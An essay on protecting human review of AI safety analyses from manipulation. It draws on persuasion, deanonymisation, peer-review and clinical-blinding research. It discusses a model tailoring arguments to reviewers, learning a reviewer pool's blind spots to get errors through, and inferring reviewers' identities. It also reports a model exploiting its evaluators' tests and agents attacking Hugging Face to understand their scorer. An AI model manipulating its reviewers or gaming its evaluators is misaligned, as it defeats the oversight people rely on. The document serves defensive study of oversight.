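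This gain is large, but it showed up only in the rankings. Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company, and those ratings shifted towards the model's recommendation by almost the same amount with personal data (27.6 points) as without (27.4). The personal arguments may have changed how people ranked companies they already rated about equally. The study had only 240 participants, so the size of the effect on rankings is also uncertain.

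### Why the results differ

The strength of the untailored message probably explains part of the difference, since personal data can add less when that message is already as good as the model can make it. Rahman and colleagues made every version of the model use the same company data and follow the same six steps of argument. The version without personal data also had to use plain statements and a flat tone, unless it was matching the person's style. It couldn't compensate for the missing personal data by adding more facts, whereas the models in the British experiment could.

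Personal facts can also be good reasons. Someone close to retirement has more reason than a 25-year-old to avoid a risky stock, and an adviser who mentions this may be helping her. But a person's income or household doesn't make a political claim, or a claim in a safety analysis, any more accurate.

The conversations in the British experiment also complicate the comparison, because even a model with no personal data read the participant's messages over an average of seven turns and could learn his objections from them. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to a conversation, which is less than what it would add if the model knew nothing about the participant. A model that submits a twenty-page analysis has no such exchange, so it could gain more from a profile. But Argyle and colleagues tested single messages, and any gain was too small for them to detect.

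In the stock experiment, the model always had the participant's first ranking and his reasons for it, even without the personal profile. The increase from 35.0% to 59.2% was therefore in addition to any advantage that information gave the model.

### From changing opinions to missing errors

Unlike most of the tasks in these studies, a reviewer's task has a right answer. Yazan and colleagues deliberately gave neither the experts nor the assistant a correct position, and Rahman and colleagues chose companies that a sensible investor could rank in any order. So when a participant changed her mind, it showed that she had been influenced but not that she had made a mistake.

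Still, participants in the stock experiment did answer a question close to a reviewer's when they judged, after the conversation, whether the model's ranking was right. Personal data had no detectable effect on this judgement, or on how intelligent or trustworthy people found the model, though they did report feeling more influenced. If reviewers behave the same way, tailoring would affect their answers to "should we release the agent?" more than their answers to "is this analysis correct?". That would be a reason to ask reviewers only the second question. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect on either.

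A task at the end of the five-day study came closest to counting the errors people missed. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to list unusual uses for a paperclip and offered a bonus for plausible ones. An assistant suggested twenty uses, ten of which were impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread or extending a wifi signal. People who had spent the week with a personalised chatbot accepted between 0.1 and 0.2 more impossible suggestions than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given the margin of error, the true difference could be as large as about half a suggestion.

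The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance and showed everyone the same ones. The test therefore measured whether a week of personalised conversation makes people less careful with an assistant, and it seems to have done so little, if at all. We can't learn from it how many errors people would miss if a model chose or hid its errors with them in mind. Most of the paperclip errors were also easy to spot.

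Expertise should make a reviewer harder to persuade. Rahman and colleagues found some sign of this in an exploratory analysis, where less experienced investors were more susceptible to the model's advice. Familiarity with AI may not offer the same protection. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow the assistant. A developer's reviewers would mostly rate their knowledge highly too, although such ratings may measure confidence as much as knowledge.

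None of these experiments told a model who would verify its answer and then counted the errors that person missed. Such an experiment would plant known errors in a set of analyses and have the model write up each one with or without a file on its reviewer. The file would need to cover what the reviewer usually checks, what she skips and which subjects she never studied. The models described here had information such as attitudes, demographics, values and hobbies, which can help make an argument appealing but would be less useful for getting an error past a reviewer. A small gain from knowing someone's age and party is therefore weak evidence about what a model could do with a reviewer's last twenty reviews.

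### Agreeing with what the reviewer already thinks

The models in the persuasion experiments had a fixed position to defend, often one the participant opposed. In the British study, the models sometimes had a participant's opinion and his reasons for it, which barely helped them change his mind. A model that is free to choose what it says could use the same information to agree with him, but the experiments did not test this.

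In the stock experiment, participants whose first ranking was further from the model's judged its advice less correct, even though they moved further towards it. The researchers had assigned the model's ranking without regard to the participant's, so chance largely determined whose model agreed with them. The agreement itself therefore probably improved their opinion of the advice. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier work in which personalisation raised people's trust in an assistant that shared their opinions. Their own assistant never agreed with the user, and its tailoring had no detectable effect on trust.

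Models can learn to do this, as the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained did with users' political opinions. They may also tend to do it without such training. Akbulut and colleagues cite a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues in which several models gave more sycophantic advice than people online did. But because the benchmark compares models with people, it doesn't show how much more a model agrees once it has a user's opinion or profile.

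In the running example, the model has to argue that the safeguards are good enough, so it can't adopt a reviewer's conclusion, but it can choose which incidents to discuss, which tests to rely on and which weaknesses to admit. If one reviewer has written that she trusts attempts to break a system more than theoretical arguments, the model can open with the attempts to break this one, however few there were. If another has complained that analyses never mention cost, it can add a page on cost.

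A reviewer's age, job title and politics probably give the model little it can use to persuade her. Her published views on coding agents and her comments on earlier analyses could give it much more, so the coordinator has more reason to hide those. The small effects in the political experiments don't rule out a large effect from this kind of information.

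## How can reviewers' identities be kept from the model, and how do they leak?

The simplest way to hide reviewers from a model is to choose them after it has finished writing. In the running example, the coordinator stores a dated copy of the safety analysis that nobody can edit, then draws three names from the pool of thirty. Nobody could leak the reviewers' names while the model was writing, because they hadn't been chosen yet. The draw has to be random, because a rota would let the model, or a colleague who writes its instructions, work out whose turn it was.

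Drawing the reviewers late protects only the first version of the analysis. If the three reviewers raise objections, the model can use their comments when it revises, and it may be able to satisfy those reviewers without fixing the weakness that worried them. The coordinator could send the revision to three new reviewers and include the earlier objections without names. A pool of thirty is enough for ten panels if all thirty are competent to judge the subject. If only five are, the model can guess from the topic roughly who will read the analysis, however late they are drawn.

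Every reviewer should also get the same text. In the worked example with styles A and B, this rule removed about half of the model's advantage, even though the panel was not hidden from the model. But then no reviewer gets an explanation written for her. A statistician has to read past a paragraph on confidence intervals that a security engineer on the same panel finds too short. The model could write appendices for different backgrounds before reviewers are drawn, and the coordinator could send all of them to everyone.

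The coordinator has to strip the reviewers' names, roles and histories from the model's context, which is everything the model can read while it works. Names can get in through margin comments in a shared draft or an email thread pasted in as background. Roles and histories have to be removed too, because "the security lead" may describe only one person at the company, and a file of her last twenty reviews would reveal more about her to the model than her name would.

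If the model keeps its memory from one reviewer to the next, it can learn from the first reviewer's questions what the panel is worried about. It might also recognise a reviewer who comes back a month later. Opening a fresh session for each reviewer prevents both. Reviewers may then get different answers to the same question, but a coordinator can compare the answers and look more closely at any claim that changes between sessions.

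A reviewer who questions the model directly gives it samples of her writing. An intermediary, such as the coordinator, can reword each question to remove the reviewer's phrasing, spelling and sign-off. The intermediary can also block the model's questions to the reviewer, such as what her background is or how much detail she would like.

Finally, the developer can keep anything that identifies a reviewer out of the training data, including initials and staff numbers. A model could use these as effectively as the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained used favourite colours. Without such markers, it will be harder for the model to link one person's verdicts across many reviews.

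The coordinator can easily check that she drew the reviewers' names late or opened a fresh session, but it is much harder to tell whether the model can still recognise reviewers from their questions.

### What a question gives away

Suppose a reviewer asks whether the analysis corrects for the developer having run forty tests on the same agent. She is probably a statistician. If the pool of thirty reviewers includes two statisticians and the model has a list of its members, the model's chance of naming her rises from one in thirty to one in two.

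Models have been good at inferring personal traits from writing for years. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to guess traits such as age, location, occupation and income. Its first guess matched the researchers' labels 85.5% of the time overall and 71.6% of the time for occupation, the trait closest to a reviewer's specialism. The clues were often incidental. One writer complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 worked out that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

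The researchers then ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool that deleted details such as places, dates, organisations and ages. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, even though the tool had removed every place name it detected. The tool worked best where people had stated a trait outright. Accuracy across all the traits tested fell by 41 percentage points in those cases, but by only 8 in the cases the researchers themselves had found hardest to infer.

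Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that posed as a friendly conversation partner while secretly trying to learn the user's location, age and sex. A second copy of GPT-4 played the users and was instructed not to reveal any of this. The chatbot steered the conversation with harmless-looking questions and guessed correctly 59.2% of the time. Simulated users may reveal more than real ones, but the result is a good reason for the intermediary to block the model's questions to reviewers.

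Each trait narrows down who a person could be, and enough traits together can identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents with web search a profile drawn from someone's writing and asked them to identify the writer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On the technology forum Hacker News, an agent correctly identified 226 of 338 users, named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for the rest. These users were easier to identify than most because they had all linked their accounts to their real identities, although the researchers removed those links before the test.

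A second test was closer to a reviewer questioning a model. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of interviews in which an AI asked 125 scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues picked the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Their agent correctly identified nine, got two wrong, and refused or gave no name for the other 22. The researchers had to check the matches by hand and concede that they can't be certain of them.

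An interview about someone's work reveals more about who they are than a few questions about a safety analysis do. But the agent had to find each scientist among everyone on the web, while the developer's model would only have to choose among thirty people.

### Why rewording hides the voice better than the expertise

*ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026) tested how far rewriting protects a reviewer's identity. Wang and Luo took 298 signed reviews from F1000, a publishing platform where reviewers give their names, and removed everything that directly identified the reviewer. Each reviewer had also published a paper on the platform, and the task was to find that paper among a median of 414 candidates from the same broad research area.

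Their program compared each review with each candidate paper's title and abstract, and with its authors' published replies to their reviewers. It scored similarity of content, which reflects what a person knows, separately from similarity of writing style. A language model then read and reranked the top twenty candidates. The correct paper came first for 34.6% of reviews, compared with 0.5% by chance. With GPT-6 Astra as the reranker, this rose to 56.4%.

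Wang and Luo then had an AI rewrite the reviews before they were given to the program. The light rewrite corrected grammar and improved clarity, and the heavy one paraphrased everything into neutral academic English. The table gives information in bits, and one bit is enough to halve the number of candidates.

| Version of the review | Correct paper first | Correct paper in top ten | Information from content | Information from style |
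|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.6% | 63.4% | 1.12 bits | 0.43 bits |
| Light rewrite | 22.1% | 56.7% | 1.12 bits | 0.37 bits |
| Heavy rewrite | 20.5% | 49.7% | 1.09 bits | 0.17 bits |

The heavy rewrite removed about 60% of the information in the style and almost none in the content. A reviewer's own paper still ranked first one time in five. Wang and Luo did not try to adapt their program to rewritten text, so a determined attacker might do better.

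The figures may not apply to a developer's reviewer pool. F1000 covers many disciplines, so its reviewers differ more in expertise than thirty people who all know about coding agents, and a full review is longer than a question. But the ranking of the two kinds of evidence probably does apply, because a good question depends on what the reviewer knows, and an intermediary couldn't remove all sign of that knowledge without removing the question.

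Arefin and Hammad (2026), in *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, show in more detail what rewording removes. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the tweet histories of 250 people under five rules: remove demographic details, replace cultural references with general terms, cut details of private life, swap niche references for broad equivalents, and turn slang into formal prose. A second model checked the result and sent back anything that still looked revealing.

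| Kind of detail | Histories containing it before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Slang and informal language | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Personal life | 81.6% | 48.4% |
| Niche references | 66.0% | 3.2% |
| Cultural references | 62.0% | 2.8% |
| Age and other demographics | 18.8% | 11.6% |

The researchers tested how much of each person's voice had survived by asking Claude to paraphrase a tweet in its author's style, using either the original history or the rewritten one. Two AI judges then chose whether Claude's paraphrase or a human's suited the author better. They preferred Claude's 49.7% of the time when Claude had the original history and 13.0% when it had the rewritten one. The same judges found that 94.8% of the rewritten histories had kept their meaning.

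This suggests that an intermediary could hide how a reviewer writes while mostly preserving what she means. However, the judges answered only yes or no to whether the overall context was intact, which is a loose test for a technical question. Suppose a reviewer asks, "Did you repeat the deletion tests with symbolic links turned on?" (A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, and a program can delete the wrong one by following it.) The rule against niche references might change this to "Did you repeat the deletion tests under other conditions?" The topic is the same, but the model can now truthfully answer yes without having tested the condition that worried her. Arefin and Hammad also didn't try to identify anyone from the rewritten histories, so their flags are only a rough guide to how anonymous the histories were.

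For a safety review, it seems better to keep the reviewer's technical terms, reword the rest, and accept that some of her expertise will show. She should see the new wording before it goes to the model, because only she knows what she meant to ask.

The coordinator can still hide who asked what. She can collect the questions from all three reviewers, mix in some standard ones she sends with every analysis, and put them to the model as a single list. The model may infer that the panel includes a statistician, but it can't give the statistician one answer and a colleague another, because every answer goes to all three reviewers.

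These precautions mean that reviewers ask fewer follow-up questions. A reviewer who gets a vague reply in a live conversation can press the point at once, but if she has to wait a day for the next list, she may let it go. As a compromise, reviewers could record a first verdict on the written analysis alone, then question the model freely and give a second verdict. The model can't use the conversation to influence the first verdict. If the second is much more favourable, the decision-maker can ask the reviewer which answer changed her mind.

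### How a model can learn a pool it has never been told about

Even if the developer removes every name and number from the training data, a model trained on the pool's verdicts can still learn the pool's habits, much as Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to exploit how its evaluators tested code. The risk is greater with a small pool that stays the same for years. Among three thousand annotators, one person's blind spot hardly affects the reward. In a pool of thirty who share the work roughly equally, a weakness common to four reviewers affects more than an eighth of the verdicts.

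Written comments make reviewers even easier to identify. If the developer deletes the names but trains on the comments, the comments still reveal the expertise and style that let Wang and Luo link reviews to people. Training on the verdicts alone would remove these clues, but the model would also lose the explanation of what was wrong with its work, which is often the most useful part of a review.

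There seems to be no published estimate of how many verdicts a model would need to learn the habits of a reviewer pool this size. A developer could check for this by setting aside a few reviewers whose verdicts never enter training. If the regular reviewers approve more and more of the model's analyses while the others don't, the model has probably learned what the regular reviewers fail to check. Replacing some of the pool every year would also help, since some of what the model had learned about the reviewers would then be out of date.

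A model that can use tools may also look for information about whatever will grade it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they seemed to do so mainly to understand how their automated scorer worked.

### What happens when authors learn who judged them

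Academic journals have tried telling authors who reviewed their papers. In a trial at the *British Medical Journal*, van Rooyen and colleagues (1999) asked some reviewers to let the authors see their names. This made no important difference to the quality of the reviews, but reviewers who were asked were more likely to decline to take part. Walsh and colleagues (2000), at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, found that signed reviews were more courteous, somewhat better, and more likely to recommend publication. That last effect is a concern if a review is meant to stop a bad analysis. Neither trial involved an author who could rewrite the paper for a particular reviewer, so they provide evidence about how being named affects reviewers, but little about how authors tailor work to them.

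Reviewers may also behave differently when they know each other's names. At a 2022 conference on uncertainty in AI, Rastogi, Song and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers and papers to discussions in which reviewers either could or couldn't see one another's names, with 289 reviewers in each group (*Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other in Peer Review Discussions*). Those who were anonymous to each other wrote 611 posts about 322 papers, and the others wrote 514 posts about 310, so anonymous reviewers wrote about 14% more posts per paper. Across the outcomes they measured, the researchers report small but significant differences in favour of anonymity. Anonymity also helps the developer's panel because a reviewer who doesn't know her colleagues' names can't mention them in a discussion that the model might later read.

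A much larger leak happened by accident. Many AI conferences run their reviewing on the website OpenReview. On the morning of 27 November 2025, ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, learned that a bug on the site could reveal the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (who oversee each paper's reviews). OpenReview fixed the bug within about an hour. By then, someone had collected the names for more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45% of the total, and the list was circulating online. The next morning, the organisers found that a commenter had publicly identified the reviewers of 600 papers.

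The organisers heard of attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers. They also found that third parties had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. They had reports that somebody might have exploited the bug as early as 11 November, so the harassment or collusion could have happened at any time during the discussions between authors and reviewers. They froze the discussions, gave every paper a new area chair, and restored all reviews and scores to their versions from before the discussions. They decided against starting again with new reviewers, which would have been simpler, because they judged that it would create too much work.

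In a retrospective published in March, ICLR (2026) dated the bug to the start of the discussion period, three weeks before the names were taken. The new area chairs had to estimate how each discussion would have ended if it had continued normally. The relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that of earlier years, which the organisers took as a sign that their approach had worked. This similarity is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but individual papers may still have gained or lost. The reset also erased score changes that reviewers had made for good reasons.

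The same leak did much less damage to ACL Rolling Review, which runs reviewing for conferences on language technology. Its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) described the effect as very minor. Nearly all of its reviews were already final, so the leak could have influenced only a few late ones. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* warned that anyone who exploited or shared the leaked names would be breaking that conference's rules. Such a warning can deter people who have a career to lose, but there is less reason to expect it to work on a model.

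ICLR authors had already submitted their papers when the names leaked, so the names were useful mainly for putting pressure on reviewers. In the running example, the reviewers' names should therefore be kept until the verdicts are final from anyone with an interest in the result, such as the product manager whose launch depends on the analysis. The coordinator should also save each verdict with the time she received it, so that she can go back to the earlier verdicts if the names leak, as ICLR did with its reviews.

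Hiding reviewers has a drawback, since someone whose name never appears can do careless work without embarrassment. But a reviewer can be anonymous to the model and still answer to the coordinator. ICLR removes reviewers from its pool if area chairs repeatedly flag their work as poor, and the authors never need to know who they were. The developer's coordinator could likewise keep a private record of each reviewer's verdicts and compare them with the agent's later test results.

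## What have clinical trials and peer review shown about assessors who know the source?

Besides hiding the reviewers from the model, a coordinator can hide the model's identity from the reviewers. Researchers in medicine and academic publishing have studied for decades how knowing the source affects an assessor's judgement. A reviewer who knows which model wrote a safety analysis is in much the same position as a doctor who knows which patients got the new drug, or a referee who knows who wrote a paper.

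### When two doctors judge the same patient

Some clinical trials have two sets of doctors judge the same patients, and only one set knows who got which treatment. Noseworthy and colleagues did this in a much-cited trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis. Plasma exchange had a significant effect according to the neurologists who knew which patients had received it, but not according to those who didn't know. However, this difference appeared at only some points in the trial and for only one of the two treatments.

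In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) collected 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. The trials covered 4,391 patients, and most tested surgery or another procedure. The outcomes usually called for judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

The researchers measured treatment effects as odds ratios. The odds of failure in a group are the number of patients who did badly divided by the number who did well. The odds ratio is the treated group's odds divided by the control group's, so the further it falls below 1, the better the treatment looks. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 0.64 times those of the blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), an exaggeration of 36%.

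Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and blinded assessors count 50 failures in the control group and 40 in the treated group, giving an odds ratio of 0.67. An exaggeration of 36% would lower the ratio to 0.43. Unblinded assessors would get that result if they counted only 30 failures in the treated group. The treatment would then seem to prevent 20 failures instead of 10, because blinded and unblinded assessors disagreed about 10 of the 200 patients.

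In the median trial, reclassifying 3% of the patients would have removed the bias. Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, so most of their disagreements must have cancelled out. A coordinator who finds that blinded and unblinded reviewers mostly agree therefore can't conclude that knowing the source does no harm.

The unblinded assessors were more lenient towards both treated and control patients. They recorded 35% fewer failures than the blinded assessors in the treated groups and 18% fewer in the control groups.

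The bias also varied widely between trials. Unblinded assessors were more optimistic about the treatment in 15 of the 21 trials, but in a trial that compared a new oral drug with its established intravenous version, they were much less optimistic about the new drug than blinded assessors were. Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against using 36% as a correction factor, because assessors' leanings differ unpredictably from trial to trial. They expect the bias to be considerably larger than average where assessors have a strong leaning, since many assessors in the sample were probably neutral.

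Unblinded assessors also exaggerate the benefit of treatments when they score patients on a scale, such as one for illness severity. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports an average exaggeration of 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40), based on 16 trials with 2,854 patients. Blinded assessors in those trials found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, so unblinded assessors overstated the benefit by about 68%, with a margin of error from 14% to 230%. In the trial with the largest bias, the assessors used a scale on which different raters normally agree closely. Training reviewers to agree with one another would therefore not remove a bias they share.

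### Are subjective judgements worse?

An assessor's expectations can influence her only when the outcome requires some judgment. Recording a death requires none, but she could call a wound "healed" when it has almost closed.

The evidence for this reasoning is limited. In trials with yes-or-no outcomes, unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment effect by 45% for clearly subjective outcomes and by 7% for moderately subjective ones. In trials that used measurement scales, the bias was 0.29 standard deviations for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.04 for moderately subjective ones. The bias was larger for the more subjective outcomes in both cases, as expected, but neither difference was statistically significant, and almost none of the trials had an objective outcome for comparison.

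Hróbjartsson and colleagues also found no sign that assessors who were more involved in running a trial were more biased. But they used involvement as a crude measure of wanting the treatment to succeed, so their result doesn't rule out that a reviewer's loyalty to her employer makes a difference.

Discussion might reduce the bias. In the one trial where the unblinded assessors reached their judgements by consensus, they were no more optimistic than the blinded ones, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the consensus was the reason.

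### Why comparing whole trials gives a different answer

Eight years later, a much larger study found no average effect of blinding. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as MetaBLIND, analysed 142 meta-analyses of 1,153 trials in total. Each meta-analysis pooled the results of several trials of similar treatments, some blinded and some not. The researchers compared the two groups within each meta-analysis, then averaged the differences.

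For subjective outcomes judged by an assessor, the odds ratios in unblinded trials were 1.01 times those in blinded trials, so the unblinded trials showed no extra benefit. Blinding the patients or the staff who treated them made no clear difference either. The table compares these results with those of Hróbjartsson and colleagues. Figures below 1 mean that unblinded assessments favoured the treatment more, and the 95% intervals are in brackets.

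| Outcome | Same patients, both kinds of assessor | Blinded trials compared with unblinded trials |
|---|---|---|
| All in the main analysis | 0.64 (0.43–0.96) | 1.01 (0.86–1.18) |
| Slightly subjective | No trials | 0.94 (0.71–1.21) |
| Moderately subjective | 0.93 (0.56–1.54) | 1.05 (0.83–1.38) |
| Highly subjective | 0.55 (0.32–0.95) | 1.10 (0.75–1.63) |

The two studies graded subjectivity on different scales, so their rows match only roughly. The MetaBLIND estimates move in the opposite direction from what doctors would expect, but the intervals are too wide to support a firm conclusion.

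The designs have opposite weaknesses. When two assessors judge the same patient, a difference between them can't come from the patient or the treatment. But few trials use both kinds of assessor, and those trials may be unusual. An unblinded doctor may also judge more carefully if she knows that a blinded colleague will see the same patient. And the assessors in these 21 trials sometimes differed in more than blinding. For instance, one examined a wound and the other saw only a photograph.

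MetaBLIND covers far more ordinary trials, but trials with blinded assessors often differ from those without them in many other ways. Those with blinded assessors had three times the odds of adequately concealing treatment allocation and twice the odds of having complete data. Adjusting for these differences one at a time barely changed the results. Moustgaard and colleagues also expect sloppier methods to make unblinded trials look more biased, so such differences don't easily explain why no bias appeared.

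Misclassification is a more likely explanation. The researchers often had to infer from a published article whether the assessors were blinded, and they usually counted a trial as unblinded if the article didn't mention blinding. Each trial misclassified this way makes the two groups more alike. The researchers had planned to repeat the analysis with only the trials whose status was certain, but there were too few.

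The results also conflict less than they seem to, because a true ratio of 0.9, an exaggeration of about 10%, would fit inside both main intervals. A later synthesis, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined 12 studies of yes-or-no outcomes and concluded with low certainty that trials without blinded assessors "may" overestimate benefits. From studies that compared assessors within the same trial, it concluded with moderate certainty that they "probably" do. Some comparisons between trials have also found a clear difference. In dental research, *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* reports effects 0.19 standard deviations larger in trials that didn't blind both patients and assessors, although this comparison doesn't separate out the assessors' contribution.

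The trials with two assessors are the better guide for a coordinator deciding whether to hide a model's name, because she wants to know whether the same reviewer would judge the same text differently. MetaBLIND suggests that the average gain may be small. It also offers some support for hiding the reviewers from the model, which resembles allocation concealment. In an unplanned analysis, Moustgaard and colleagues found that trials without adequate concealment exaggerated odds ratios by about 10%.

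### The same papers, with and without names

Peer review is closer to the running example, because reviewers read an argument and recommend whether to accept it. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) ran an experiment at a computer science conference on web search and data mining, reported in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups, only one of which saw authors' names and affiliations. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, except a few that received three reviews in total.

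The researchers used the blinded reviewers' scores to measure each paper's quality, then tested whether reviewers who saw the names favoured certain papers over others of the same measured quality. The odds of a favourable score were 2.10 times as high for papers from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook, 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author, and 1.58 times as high for papers from a top university. If a paper would otherwise have a 30% chance of a favourable score, these increases would raise it to 47%, 41% and 40% respectively. The odds were 0.78 times as high for papers with a female author, but that difference could have been due to chance.

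Seeing the names changed which papers reviewers favoured, but the average score was almost the same in both groups. A developer therefore couldn't detect this kind of bias from average scores and would have to compare how its reviewers treat particular models.

Names also affected which papers people wanted to review. Before the conference assigned papers, reviewers indicated which ones interested them. Those who saw names chose 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for the others, and leaned towards papers from top universities and companies. The two groups may therefore have had different reasons for reading the same paper, such as having followed the author's work for years or just liking the title. Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates their results.

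Some of the apparent bias could also be good judgement, and this would be true even if a computer had assigned the papers at random. Two blinded reviewers give only a rough measure of quality, and their scores had a correlation of just 0.38. If papers from top companies really are better on average, they will still tend to be better than other papers with the same blind score, because the score misses part of the difference. Reviewers who saw the names but ignored them would therefore still favour the company papers.

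When the experiment ended, the blinded reviewers learned the authors' names, and all four reviewers of each paper discussed it. The previously blinded reviewers then changed 41 scores and the others changed 32, a difference that could be due to chance. Learning the names seems to have had little effect on reviewers who had already committed to a score, which is encouraging for a coordinator who wants to reveal a model's identity after reviewers submit their verdicts.

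### A paper by a laureate and a novice

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided both difficulties by using a single paper, written by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 citations at the time and Inoua had 42. Because they had written the paper together, the editor of a finance journal could truthfully send it out under either name or neither. He invited 3,299 people to review it and received 534 reports.

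The cleanest comparison covers 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author. They agreed to review the paper before they could see who had written it, so the name can't have affected who took part. They then received one of three versions:

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua, the novice | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 24% |
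| Smith, the laureate | 23% | 19% | 59% |

A panel makes the effect larger. If three reviewers vote independently and it takes at least two votes to reject the paper, it survives 28% of the time under Inoua's name, 53% with no name, and 87% under Smith's. A majority vote reduces the influence of one eccentric reviewer but strengthens a tendency that all three share.

Smith's name also raised the ratings on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions. Reviewers could judge that from the data in front of them, so his name seems to give them less reason to change their answer than it might on something they couldn't check, such as whether he handled the data honestly. Huber and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a halo effect, in which people who know one good thing about someone assume other good things.

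The result for the novice depends on how the editor invites reviewers. When the invitation named Inoua as the author, the people who agreed to review his paper were milder than those who learned his name only from the manuscript. With names in the invitations, the novice's disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, although the laureate's advantage remained. If reviewers can choose which analyses to take on, a coordinator who tests the effect of a model's name will measure both how it changes verdicts and how it changes who volunteers. She would have to assign the analyses herself to separate the two effects.

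We can't tell from one paper how large the effect usually is, and few authors differ in prestige as much as Smith and Inoua. Tomkins and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rebecca Blank at the *American Economic Review*, with 1,498 papers, in which blinding made no significant difference to authors from the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked institutions. The effect of prestige seems to depend on the field and on how prestigious the author is.

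### Did blind reviewers choose better papers?

These experiments show that names change verdicts, but not which verdicts were right. The 48% of reviewers who rejected the anonymous paper may have been right, or those who saw Smith's name may have been right to think it better than it looked. To find out, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reviewers.

In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Timothy Pleskac and three colleagues had 530 submissions to a conference on decision research rated with and without authors' names. Only 40% of the submissions that ranked at the top under one system also did so under the other. The ratings were only moderately reliable under either system, so much of this disagreement would have occurred between any two sets of reviewers and can't be attributed to blinding.

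The researchers then found that ratings with and without names predicted eventual publication about equally well. The same was true for the quality of the posters, in the subset that someone judged. Neither kind of rating predicted the quality of the talks, the number of questions or the size of the audience. But the conference had already selected these talks, so their ratings probably varied too little to predict much.

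In *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, Uchida (2025) randomly assigned 245 reviewers for a neuroscience conference to see authors' names or not, and gave each of 657 submissions to two reviewers of each kind. Reviewers who saw the names scored students' submissions almost 0.25 standard deviations lower than others. Blinding reduced that gap by more than 60%, and the gap in scores between higher-ranked and lower-ranked institutions by about 30%. Using only the blind scores would have nearly eliminated the difference in acceptance rates between students and others.

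Five years later, the papers that blind reviewers would have chosen had done about as well as those chosen by reviewers who saw author names. The study was large enough to rule out an average difference of more than five citations. Blind reviewers' scores also predicted quality as well as the other reviewers' scores did.

Blinding changed many verdicts but left their overall accuracy about the same, so removing a prestige effect is not the same as removing an error. Removing it improves accuracy only if prestige predicts quality much less well than reviewers assume (less than half as well, by the calculation based on MacCoun's lens model).

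These results fit two explanations. Reviewers may have given names about twice the weight they deserved, which would do as much harm as ignoring them. Or names may matter so little compared with ordinary disagreement between reviewers that hiding them has no visible effect on accuracy.

The measures of quality probably favour the reviewers who saw names. A well-known author's paper may attract more citations than an equally good one by a student, and the journals that later accepted these papers may also have known who wrote them. Even so, blind reviewers' scores did just as well on these measures, so blind reviewers may have been better at recognising quality independent of reputation.

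To find out why reviewers marked students down, Uchida ran a second experiment at the same conference. Reviewers predicted each paper's citations and publication, how good the talk would be, and how much the author and the conference would benefit from accepting it. Most of the gap in scores came from considerations other than the paper itself, especially an expectation that students would give worse talks, and some came from mistaken beliefs about the papers. Reviewers of a safety analysis could similarly end up judging whether the model that wrote it is generally impressive instead of whether the analysis is correct.

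Neither the reviewers' predictions about quality nor the other considerations explained the preference for highly ranked institutions, which suggests that many reviewers simply liked those institutions. Uchida could show this only because the blind scores measured each submission without its authors' names. Without those scores, much of the preference would have looked like an accurate judgement about quality.

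The direction of a bias can be hard to guess. Neuroscience reviewers who saw names penalised students, but reviewers in a study by Pleskac and colleagues favoured papers whose first author was a PhD student. They also favoured papers with senior co-authors, and rated papers with Asian first authors lower than those with white first authors. A developer therefore can't assume that its reviewers will overrate its own model or the most famous one. They may be hardest on the model they work with every day, because they have seen it fail.

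### What carries over to reviewing AI

The experiments are good reason to think that a model's name can change how reviewers judge the same text, and that neither using a panel nor getting a high rate of agreement guards against this. A coordinator could measure the effect with a similar experiment, randomly assigning reviewers to see the same analyses with or without the model's name and later checking which verdicts held up. This check may be fairer for a safety analysis than for a paper, because tests can show whether the coding agent deletes files, whereas citations partly reflect fame.

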